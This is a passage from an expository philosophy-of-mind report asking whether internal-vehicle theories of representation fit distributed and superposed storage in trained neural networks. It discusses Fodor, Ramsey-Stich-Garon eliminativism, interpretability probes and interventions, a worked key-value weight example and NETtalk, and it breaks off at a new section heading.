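# Whether internal-vehicle theories of mental representation apply to distributed representations in trained neural networks

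## What vehicle theories claim and how trained networks store information

A mental representation is an internal state that stands for something else, as a memory of a street stands for the street. Much of cognitive science uses such states to explain thought and behaviour. For example, a person who sees a cab approaching enters a state that stands for the cab, and that state causes them to step back. Philosophers call the state the vehicle and what it stands for the content. Internal-vehicle theories claim that the vehicles are inside the thinker and that thinking consists of some vehicles causing others.

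These theories developed alongside the digital computer, which stores separate symbols at separate addresses in memory. An artificial neural network instead consists of many simple units with adjustable connections between them, and training typically spreads what the network learns over a great many of these connections. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether anything in such a network counts as a vehicle. The answer matters to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, because much of that work is a search for internal parts that have a meaning.

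### Vehicle and content

The vehicle of a street map is paper and ink, and the content is the layout of the streets. The paper can fold even though the streets don't, and the map can show a motorway in red even if the motorway isn't red. The vehicle and content also go wrong in different ways. Coffee can ruin the paper and ink, but if the map still shows a bridge that the city has demolished, the content is mistaken even though the ink is undamaged.

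Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content, according to *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its example is a 2020 paper on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote that weights connect features, which places features inside the network, and also that neurons recognise "dog related features", which places them in the picture. Distinguishing the two senses separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which parts of it do the representing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw the same distinction and add that vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually produce the output, a causal process that their content makes intelligible.

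Carrying information is not enough to make something a vehicle. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mental representation observes that the rings in a tree stump correlate with the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them. Engineers use the word "representation" more loosely, for nearly any activity between a network's input and its output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that on this usage the representational theory of mind claims only that some things are causally relevant to processing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find the loose usage harmless in engineering and object only when someone draws large conclusions from it. They argue that anyone who does so must identify the vehicles, show how these contribute to success and failure on a task, and explain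 their causal role in the processing.

The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie also use "vehicle theory" for an account of consciousness, which holds that having an experience is the same thing as having certain vehicles in the brain, whatever processes act on them. A person can accept everything below about vehicles and still reject that account.

### Two kinds of internalism

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A speaker on Earth and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet". Putnam concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains, that the first speaker is talking about water and the second about the other liquid, though nothing inside their heads differs.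 If he is right, the surroundings help determine what some thoughts are about, a view called externalism about content.

Content externalism doesn't imply that thoughts themselves are outside the body. Donald Davidson compares them to sunburn, which must be caused by the sun but is still on the skin. The claim that some vehicles lie outside the body is a further one, called vehicle externalism or, more commonly, the extended mind. The usual example, which PhilPapers gives in its summary of the topic, is a notebook or phone that serves as part of someone's memory. The two externalisms are logically independent, and many philosophers accept one and deny the other.

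Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, noticed that both sides of the dispute about content usually take internal vehicles for granted. The Twin Earth thought experiment depends on them, because it requires copying the inner state while changing the world around it. Hurley questioned this assumption. Neuroscientists already accept that a relation between distant events in one brain can carry a content, and she saw no obvious principle that allows this but rules out relations between the brain and a sheet of paper. She left the question open, but she did propose a way to draw the boundary of a vehicle. The vehicle is what remains of the full explanation of a particular thought after subtracting whatever explains why thoughts of that type exist at all, such as upbringing and evolution. By this rule, a network's training history helps to explain its states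 but is not part of them.

A language model, a network that learns to predict text, trains on what people wrote, and its states may well owe their content to those people and to the things they wrote about. Because vehicles are distinct from content, the vehicles could still all be inside the model. The common objection that such a model has no contact with the world is about content, and critics need a further argument to extend it to vehicles.

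### The classical view

Jerry Fodor gave the classical view its best-known form in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. On his account, to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a certain relation to an internal sentence with that meaning. The relation counts as belief because of the sentence's role in reasoning and action. Thinking is a causal sequence of such sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes Fodor's slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", which means that a state with content can cause something only if a vehicle with that content is actually present.

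Fodor also held that these internal sentences have parts. Someone who intends to do P and Q has an internal sentence that contains the sentence they would have if they intended only to do P. Nearly everyone agrees that the content "P and Q" is complex, but Fodor made the stronger claim that the mental event is complex too. He argued for these parts from systematicity, the claim that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The position is still current. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, class it among the theories on which much of cognition consists in formal computations over mental representations.

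Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reached a similar view from computing in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as a component of a larger structure, called an expression. A physical symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy them. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They called this an empirical claim that could be false, so a capable neural network is a test case for it.

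The test is hard to apply. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn were hostile to neural networks as models of thought, but they granted that a network could "implement" a classical architecture. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) quotes this concession and remarks that they never explained how to recognise such a case. Failing to see symbols on first inspection of a network therefore does little to show that it has none.

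Daniel Dennett had raised a different worry in a review of Fodor's book. A programmer remarks that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful because an opponent can expect to chase the queen around the board, but no line in the program means "get the queen out early". Fodor answered by separating representations from the rules that operate on them. The program explicitly represents the board, but it never uses a rule about the queen, so the theory doesn't require one to be written down. This answer works for chess programs, where anyone can look up which items are data and which are instructions, but that distinction is much harder to draw in a neural network.

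### Weights and activations

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to follow by hand. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units (units between input and output) and one output. Write x for the list of inputs, h and g for the two hidden layers, and y for the output:

h = ReLU(xW₁)  
g = ReLU(hW₂)  
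y = ReLU(gW₃)

Each W is a table of numbers, one for each connection between one layer and the next. ReLU(n) is the larger of n and 0, so it turns negative numbers into zero. With the first table that Geiger and colleagues chose, the first hidden layer comes out as follows:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)  
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

When every input is 0 or 1, the first two hidden units are both 0 if the first pair of inputs match, and exactly one of these units is 1 if the inputs differ. The other two hidden units do the same for the second pair. The later layers compare these results, and y is 0 when both pairs match or both differ, and positive otherwise.

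The numbers in the tables are the weights. Geiger and colleagues stipulated them, whereas an ordinary network learns its weights in training, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The values of h and g are activations, which last for only one input. With the same weights, the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) for the input (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the input (0, 1, 1, 1).

Both weights and activations are candidates for vehicles. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory warns against conflating the contents a network stores in its weights with the contents of the activations that pass through it. He argues that a single model may have several kinds of vehicle. In language models, for example, a direction in activation space may carry a content, and so may the distance between two activations, provided some operation in the network uses that distance. Attention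 heads, which compare activations from different places in a text, perform such an operation.

The distinction between weights and activations has a rough counterpart in psychology. A lasting belief that Abraham Lincoln was president resembles what a network has in its weights, and a passing thought of Lincoln resembles an activation. But weights fit the classical view awkwardly. In Newell and Simon's systems, expressions are stored in memory and separate processes work on them, whereas weights both store what the network has learned and turn one layer's activations into the next. A classical theorist could say that only activations are vehicles, and that weights are like the unwritten rule about the queen, built into the system without being represented. That would avoid some of the difficulty that tangled weights pose for the theory, but it would also mean that a network has a vehicle for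 a learned fact only while it is processing something relevant.

### Local, distributed and superposed storage

Storage is local when one unit or weight carries only one item. Early work on image classifiers suggested that some networks store information this way, with one unit for red and another for vertical edges. Storage is distributed when many units or weights carry an item together and each also helps to carry others.

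The small network contains a mild example of an item spread over several units. In the first hidden layer, no single unit settles whether the first pair of inputs match. If h₁ is zero, the inputs may match or x₂ may be larger, so one has to look at h₁ and h₂ together. The same two units also show which input is larger when the inputs differ. In the second hidden layer, a single unit is enough, because it adds h₁ and h₂ and is therefore zero exactly when the pair match.

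In superposition, several items share the same units or weights, often more items than there are dimensions. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, but a network that has to keep three items in them can assign the items directions 120 degrees apart. When one item is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along each of the others gives −½, which ReLU sets to zero. When two items are present together, each reads ½ where it should read 1. Sharing therefore causes little error if the items seldom occur together, and more error the more often they do. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Williams and colleagues report that many interpretability researchers now suspect large models encode most of what they track in this way.

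Superposition can be compatible with vehicle theories. The three directions in the plane are distinct, so each could count as a vehicle, even though no unit is dedicated to any one of them. But superposition weakens the idea that one can change an item without altering its neighbours at all.

### Probes, interventions and Harding's three tests

A probe is a simple model, usually a linear classifier, that researchers train on labelled examples to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, then test on new examples. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or a weight, made to see how the output changes. In the small network, the input (1, 0, 1, 1) gives a positive output because the pairs disagree. If h₁ is then set to 0, the value it would have had if the first two inputs had matched, and the rest of the calculation proceeds, the output drops to zero,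 as it would if those inputs did match. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention because the new value comes from another possible input.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses these tools to make the philosophical notion of representation testable by experiment. She asks whether a network's activations carry information about a property, whether the network uses that information for its task, and whether the activations could misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. She takes the vehicle to be primarily the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs. A single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it.

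A successful probe is enough to show that a network's activations h carry information about a property Z. The amount is the mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So if Z has two equally likely values, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the probe's expected error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about Z.

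Carrying information is a very weak requirement for representation. If it were sufficient, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes, nothing special would prevent language models from representing the world. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who wears prism glasses that flip the visual image and so reaches left for things on the right. It is natural to say that the person's visual system has misrepresented where things are, yet the visual state carries exactly as much information about the scene as it would without the glasses. Landau and Keren add a statistical worry, from a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, that larger models offer more accidental correlations to find.

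To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding proposes reducing that information, leaving information about other properties intact, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If an intervention removes the information about grammatical number, the split should move towards 50–50. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model had been using number. Leaving other information intact is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties, so a change aimed at number may disrupt the grammar of the whole sentence.

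The last test starts with a model's error. In Harding's invented example, BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes label the word a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If the suspicion is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more grammatical.

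No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because it would have to check every plausible probe and every other property the intervention might have disturbed. Harding treats the tests as an ideal that real experiments approach more or less closely. She allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties a network represents if no intervention can separate them. In practice, a model can pass some tests and fail others. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* turned Fodor's criteria for concepts into experiments, and the models of 2022 met several of the criteria but failed those about causes.

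### Four assumptions and what each predicts

The classical view combines claims that could be true or false independently. This report divides them into four below, though neither Fodor nor Newell and Simon divided them this way.

Internal-vehicle theories assume that the vehicles of representation are inside the system. If so, a network's internals should be enough to explain its behaviour, given the input. This is almost trivially true of a language model that answers one question, because the output is calculated from the input and the weights. The assumption could fail only where a system's output affects its later input, as when it controls a body or reads notes it wrote earlier.

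If each content has a separable vehicle, an interpretability researcher should find the same units across inputs and methods, and should be able to change one without changing the rest. A unit can be a single neuron, a direction or a group of weights. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells and organs without asking which are the real parts, and they think interpretability researchers could do the same. That is sensible advice for research, but Fodor would find it harder to accept, because his theory requires there to be a fact about which symbols are present when a thought occurs.

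Complex vehicles have parts, so a researcher should be able to take a network's state for "the dog bites the man", recover the parts for the dog, the man and the biting, and recombine them so that the network behaves as if it had read "the man bites the dog". Decoding the parts with a probe isn't enough, because the network may never operate on them. Hurley thought it was a confusion to infer that vehicles are structured because their contents are. She imagined Mycroft, who rarely leaves his armchair and has sentence-like structures in his brain because a Martian programmed them in, and Marlowe, who has only a tangled neural network shaped by a lifetime of talking and acting. She judged Marlowe the more secure case of a genuine thinker. Her intuition is plausible, but it concerns who counts as a thinker and leaves open what researchers will find inside any particular network.

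Vehicle theories assume that a vehicle's content fits its causal role, so changing the vehicle should change behaviour in the way the content predicts. This assumption is the closest to Harding's tests, and Yetman builds a similar requirement into his own account. But he notes that a map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto when someone holds it back to front and reliably gets lost. A vehicle's effect on behaviour depends on the procedure that uses it, so predicting behaviour from content always involves a guess about that procedure.

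Three groups of critics have reason to expect different results, which the table lists. Holists think content belongs to the state of the network as a whole. Enactivists understand cognition as an organism's activity in its world, and radical enactivists deny that basic forms of cognition have content. Deflationists regard talk of content as a useful gloss on internal states, and deny that there is any further relation between those states and what they are said to represent.

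| Assumption | If it holds | Holist | Enactivist | Deflationist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles are internal | Internal states suffice to explain behaviour | They suffice, but only taken all together | Explanations must include body and surroundings | Internal causes suffice; content is a gloss |
| Separable vehicles | Units recur and can be changed singly | Changing one content disturbs many | Separable mechanisms, perhaps, without content | Units vary with the researcher's purpose |
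| Vehicles have parts | Parts can be recovered and recombined | Structured behaviour from unstructured states | Structure comes from practice and public language | Parts are useful for some explanations |
| Content fits causal role | Changes have the effects the content predicts | Side effects swamp the predicted effect | Effects follow, but need no content to explain them | Predictions succeed and settle nothing further |

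Experiments can decide between the vehicle theorist and the holist, because the two expect different results in the second, third and fourth rows. Deflationism is harder to refute, because the deflationist expects the same success as the vehicle theorist in the fourth row and disputes only what it means. John Krakauer and William Ramsey make a related point about neuroscience, which Sprevak and Fallon summarise in *Intro to the Symposium*: an explanation that treats internal states as mere "causal mediators" may predict as well as one that treats them as representations. Krakauer and Ramsey would require stronger evidence and ask how later computations use the state. Harding's test for misrepresentation partly meets this demand, since it requires a state that is wrong and whose correction repairs the output, and a mere link in a causal chain cannot be wrong. A critic can still describe the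 repair as one more causal effect.

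## A network that stores sixteen propositions in the same weights

People ordinarily think of beliefs as items that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain no such items, because each weight helps to store many of the things the network has learned. Their target was folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs don't exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs don't exist.

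The argument also threatens the classical view, which requires separable vehicles at least as much as folk psychology does. It depends on the inference that vehicles spread over many weights are not separable, which simple arithmetic can test.

### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues attribute to common sense three claims about beliefs, which they call propositional modularity. The first is that beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning a person can acquire or lose one without the rest. The second is that they are semantically interpretable, meaning each has a content. The third is that they help cause other beliefs and behaviour.

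In the main example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough for that inference. Common sense supposes that there is a fact about whether he used the train belief, the hotel belief, or both.

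Older models of memory fit this picture. In the semantic networks of the early 1970s, each proposition is a node with labelled links to concepts. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others, and can check whether a search of the network reached the node for "cats have paws".

Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also stops believing that he unplugged something, so beliefs probably come and go in small groups. She otherwise grants that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity, but disputes what this requires inside the head.

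### Networks A and B

Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Each input is a sentence coded as sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified two sentences outside the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

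According to Ramsey and colleagues, no part of Network A stands for any one proposition. Many weights and hidden units help produce each answer, and each helps encode many propositions. The researchers concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in the computation.

They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this addition would be one new node. Network B's weights differ from Network A's in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues could not match these differences to the added proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists. The researchers concluded that connectionist theory (the theory of the mind as a neural network) has no way to describe what all these networks have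 in common, whereas common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, about which psychologists can generalise.

The comparison between networks A and B lacks a control. Training usually starts from random weights, and two networks that start from different weights normally end up different even if they learn exactly the same sentences. Without such a pair to compare against, it is hard to say how much of the difference between A and B is due to the sentence about fish eggs.

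Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if a certain kind of network model turns out to be the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives them. These models have widely distributed storage and hidden units with no natural symbolic reading, and they are offered as models of psychology itself, not of the hardware underneath. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether such models would prove to be the best account. They expected that Fodor and Pylyshyn might welcome the conditional and argue that the models are wrong because people obviously have beliefs. They also conceded that discovering a hidden but functionally discrete encoding in such a network would seriously undermine their argument, though they thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely.

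### Extended and superposed storage

The argument depends on separating two senses of "distributed". The philosopher Tim van Gelder wrote his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), on what the word means because nobody had given a systematic answer. In the weakest sense, a distributed item is merely extended, meaning it takes up many units. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, which summarises his later work, notes that this sense doesn't distinguish neural networks from classical systems. Defenders of mental imagery, for example, think an image extends over an area of cortex, but they count it as a classical representation.

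Van Gelder preferred a stronger criterion, superposition, in which the same resources represent several items. Superposition comes in degrees, because items can share some resources and not others, and the degree depends on what one counts as a resource. It is also common. Van Gelder notes in his short entry *Distributed vs. local representation* that one set of weights in a standard feedforward network represents many associations between inputs and outputs.

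An item can be spread across many storage locations and still be separable from the others. Ramsey and colleagues themselves discuss a word processor that scatters the parts of a sentence around a computer's memory. Anyone who knows the addresses can erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Daniel Haybron, in a 2000 paper whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, argued that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored items comes from superposition, the storage of many items in the same weights. He thought such explanations could work even with superposition.

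### Three pairs in one table of weights

A table of eight weights is enough to test the matter. It connects four inputs to two outputs, and it has to store three pairs. Each pair consists of a key, the input that calls up the item, and a value, the output that should result:

k₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1), v₁ = (3, 1)  
k₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1), v₂ = (1, 3)  
k₃ = (1, 1, −1, −1), v₃ = (1, 1)

The outer product of a key and a value, written kᵀv, is a table with a row for each number in the key and a column for each number in the value. Each entry is the product of the two numbers. Adding the three outer products gives the weights:

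W = k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + k₃ᵀv₃, with rows (5, 5), (3, −1), (3, 3), (1, −3)

All three pairs contribute to every weight. The 5 at the top left is 3 + 1 + 1, and the −3 at the bottom right is 1 − 3 − 1. To read the store, multiply a key by the table and divide by 4, the sum of the squares of the key's entries. For k₁, the first column adds up to 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 12 and the second to 5 − 1 + 3 − 3 = 4, so the reading is (3, 1), which is v₁. The general rule is

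reading for kⱼ = Σᵢ (kⱼ·kᵢ / 4) vᵢ

where kⱼ·kᵢ is the sum of the products of matching entries. These keys are orthogonal, which means that this sum is 0 for any two different keys, so each key retrieves its own value and nothing else.

Subtracting k₃ᵀv₃ changes every weight by exactly 1, up or down, and the rows become (4, 4), (2, −2), (4, 4), (2, −2). Reading with the third key now gives (0, 0), while the first still gives (3, 1) and the second (1, 3). The subtraction removes the third pair without affecting the others, even though they were all spread over the same eight weights.

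The result depends on the keys. Suppose the third key is instead (1, 1, 1, −1). It then overlaps with both of the others, since k₃·k₁ and k₃·k₂ are 2. Simply adding the outer products would give wrong readings, but training could find weights that give the right ones, such as (4, 4), (0, −4), (4, 4), (4, 0). Subtracting k₃ᵀv₃ from these weights removes the third pair, but it also subtracts half of v₃ from each of the other two readings.

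| Store | Reading for k₁ | Reading for k₂ | Reading for k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal keys, all pairs stored | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Orthogonal keys, k₃ᵀv₃ subtracted | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Overlapping keys, all pairs stored | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Overlapping keys, k₃ᵀv₃ subtracted | (2.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) |
| Overlapping keys, corrected subtraction | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |

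The last row shows that overlapping keys don't always prevent a clean deletion. Someone who knows all three keys can subtract the matrix with rows (0, 0), (2, 2), (0, 0), (−2, −2), which clears the third pair and leaves the others unchanged. But this correction depends on what else is in the store. It also works only because the third key isn't a weighted sum of the other two. With five keys and four inputs, at least one key must be a weighted sum of the rest, and then nobody can change its reading without changing another key's reading.

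So even if every weight helps to store everything, it doesn't follow that nothing is separable. The example is also evidence against the claim that networks storing the same piece of information share no feature the theory can describe, because every table that stores the first pair satisfies k₁W = (12, 4), whatever else it stores. Methods for editing single facts in language models rely on similar arithmetic.

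However, the eight weights don't determine which pairs they store, which is a problem for the classical view. The first table is also the sum of two outer products, one that pairs its first column with (1, 0) and one that pairs its second column with (0, 1). A researcher has to know which keys the system uses before identifying the separable items.

### Overlap in Network A

Network A is much closer to the overlapping case. Its sixteen input codes span only six dimensions, so many of them are exactly related. For example, the code for "Dogs have fur" equals the code for "Cats have fur" plus "Dogs have paws" minus "Cats have paws", and all four sentences are in the training set. In a single table of weights, changing the output for one of these sentences would also change it for at least one of the other three.

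A single table couldn't do Network A's task. Dogs must score higher than fish for legs and lower for scales, but without hidden units the gap between the two animals is the same for every attribute. The hidden units remove this constraint by transforming their inputs nonlinearly. The totals that enter them still obey the exact relations, though, so a change aimed at one sentence tends to affect others. Ramsey and colleagues may therefore be right that the sixteen propositions can't be cleanly separated in Network A, but they would need to show this from the codes and weights, because widespread storage alone doesn't establish it.

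The same overlap probably explains why the network gave the right answer for "Cats have legs". The code for that sentence equals the code for "Cats have fur" plus the code for "Dogs have legs" minus the code for "Dogs have fur", all true sentences from the training set. A store with orthogonal keys would keep its items separate, but it would give no answer for a new orthogonal key.

A person could, however, add Network B's extra sentence to Network A by hand, by changing only the four weights that lead from the ninth input unit to the hidden units. By an accident of the coding, "Fish have eggs" (11110000 11001000) turns on the ninth and tenth input units, and none of the original sixteen sentences turns on either. The four weights can be chosen so that each hidden unit gets the same total as for "Fish have gills", which makes the output again above 0.9. The answers to the original sixteen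 sentences can't change, because their ninth input is 0.

The weights added for fish eggs would also affect "Dogs have eggs". But they play no role when the input is "Dogs have fur", so in this version of the network, the question that Ramsey and colleagues called senseless has an answer. This is some evidence against their contrast between the two networks, but it doesn't separate the original sixteen propositions from one another.

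### Which stored item was the cause?

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, trace the argument to the idea that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every representation they encode is active too. They built a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

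The three-pair store supports Forster and Saidel's objection, at least as an objection to a general claim about superposed storage. When the input is k₁ and the keys are orthogonal, the network uses all eight weights, but the second and third pairs contribute exactly zero to the output. Each pair's outer product is therefore both distributed and causally discrete, so a defender of the original argument can't reply that nothing in such a model is both. The example doesn't show that every trained network has separable causes.

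Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, proposed a way to identify which beliefs cause an action without finding a separate state for each belief. *Do True Believers Exist?* (Stich 1991) quotes Clark's name for the view, "dog-legged realism", and explains his test, which counts a belief as a cause of an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number, wouldn't have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. So the first belief caused the call and the second didn't, even if the two are stored together.

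Stich answered with the example of Clouseau. Even if only the train belief led Clouseau to his conclusion, without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the train belief wasn't a cause. Stich pointed out that such cases are common, because people often have more than one sufficient reason for what they conclude or do.

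Stich's objection is a good one against the test as Clark stated it, but it doesn't show that superposed storage leaves the question without an answer. The three-pair store suggests a way to repair the test. Let k₁ stand for the train and k₂ for the hotel, and give both keys the same value, which means that the butler is lying. If only k₁ is active, the train pair supplies the whole output, regardless of what Clouseau would have remembered without that pair. If both keys are active, each pair supplies half. One can therefore keep Clark's test by holding the active keys fixed while removing a pair. But this repair works only if the pairs' contributions can be told apart, a requirement Clark had hoped to avoid.

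Network A is also a poor model of Clouseau. It processes one sentence at a time and never infers one stored proposition from another, so the question of which belief he used can't arise.

Ramsey and colleagues also considered whether beliefs could be patterns of hidden-unit activity or dispositions to produce those patterns. They rejected the patterns (discussed in the next section) because activations, unlike beliefs, don't last when they aren't being used. Dispositions do last, but they argued that in a network like theirs the disposition to produce one pattern is inseparable from the disposition to produce another. Superposition doesn't guarantee this inseparability. In the store with orthogonal keys, subtracting an outer product removes one disposition and leaves the rest.

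### Does common sense care about vehicles?

Even if a network has no separable vehicles, eliminativism follows only if beliefs, as commonly understood, require them. Clark came to deny that they do. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark stopped requiring beliefs to be straightforward causes of behaviour. Instead, Clark required that anyone who grasps a concept be able to recognise their own past mistakes in applying it, and sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich replied that his cat surely couldn't recognise such mistakes, yet many members of his family would insist that it has beliefs. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark suggests that the only vehicles of everyday beliefs may be "whole situated organisms". The worked example can't count against that view, because the view implies nothing about whether the weights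 contain separable items.

In a 1998 paper (abstract also on PhilArchive), Scott Sehon accepted that if certain connectionist models are correct, mental states aren't functionally discrete causes of behaviour, but he denied that everyday explanations of action are causal. The worked example weakens his first claim if that claim rests on superposition alone, but it has no bearing on whether everyday explanations are causal.

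Stich himself lost confidence in eliminativism. Beliefs could exist even if common sense is badly wrong about them, just as the planets exist even though Ptolemy was badly wrong about them. By 1991 Stich suspected that there was no determinate fact about whether such errors show that beliefs don't exist. In 1994 he complained that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people think without doing the experiments.

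Egan offers the most direct criticism of the argument. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because each proposition lacks a distinct structure, it also lacks a causal role. She objects that this follows only if a representation must be a discrete structure to cause anything, which they never show. She draws a comparison with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect in molecular genetics even though the complex of chemicals that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The three-pair store supports her objection, since an outer product can have its own effect without having its own weights.

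She also defends a minimal reading of folk psychology, on which beliefs are internal causes with content, however a brain or computer realises them. Her evidence is that children of six or seven can already explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, while nothing suggests that they have opinions about cognitive architecture. On this reading, folk psychology would be false of a robot whose movements Martians controlled from afar, but no discovery about distributed storage would refute it. This defence of belief is plausible, and it would stand even if the worked example had failed. Fodor can't use it, because his theory specifies how beliefs are realised. He has to explain where in the network the internal sentences are.

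## Clusters of hidden-unit activity as vehicles

Networks that learn the same task usually end up with different weights, so any vehicles they share are more likely to be patterns of hidden-unit activity. Some of the earliest evidence of such patterns came from NETtalk, a 1980s network that turned English spelling into speech sounds.

### NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network with 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. The network takes in seven letters at a time and must produce the sound of the middle one. It needs the other six because English spelling is irregular. The "a" in "gave", for example, doesn't sound like the "a" in "have". The output units stand for features of speech, such as voicing and vowel height, so a combination of several units represents each sound.

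The weights began as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. After each word, the backpropagation algorithm calculated how much each weight had contributed to the error and adjusted it accordingly. On 1,024 words of a child's speech, the network reached 95% correct sounds after 50 passes. It got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child, without training on them. A version with 120 hidden units reached 90% on a dictionary of 20,012 words. The dictionary takes up nearly 2 million bits, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights of the standard network hold only about 80,000 bits, so the network couldn't have memorised it.

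For any given input, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked at the whole layer. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they calculated the average activity of each of the 80 hidden units. This gave them 79 lists of 80 numbers, and each list is a point in an 80-dimensional space. A clustering algorithm joined the nearest points into groups, then joined the nearest groups, until all the points belonged to one tree. The main division in the tree completely separated the vowels from the consonants. Within the vowels, pairings with the same letter tended to be close together, whereas the consonants were grouped more by sound.

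Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the researchers couldn't match individual units across networks, but the trees were nearly the same. Ramsey and colleagues' comparison of Networks A and B lacked this control. The result shows that networks with different weights can still share features that a theory can describe.

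A clustering algorithm produces a tree from any set of points, so only this tree's match with phonetics and its recurrence across networks count as evidence. The training targets explain part of the match. NETtalk's output code has units for vowel height, which consonants hardly ever use, so the targets already separate vowels from consonants.

### State-space semantics

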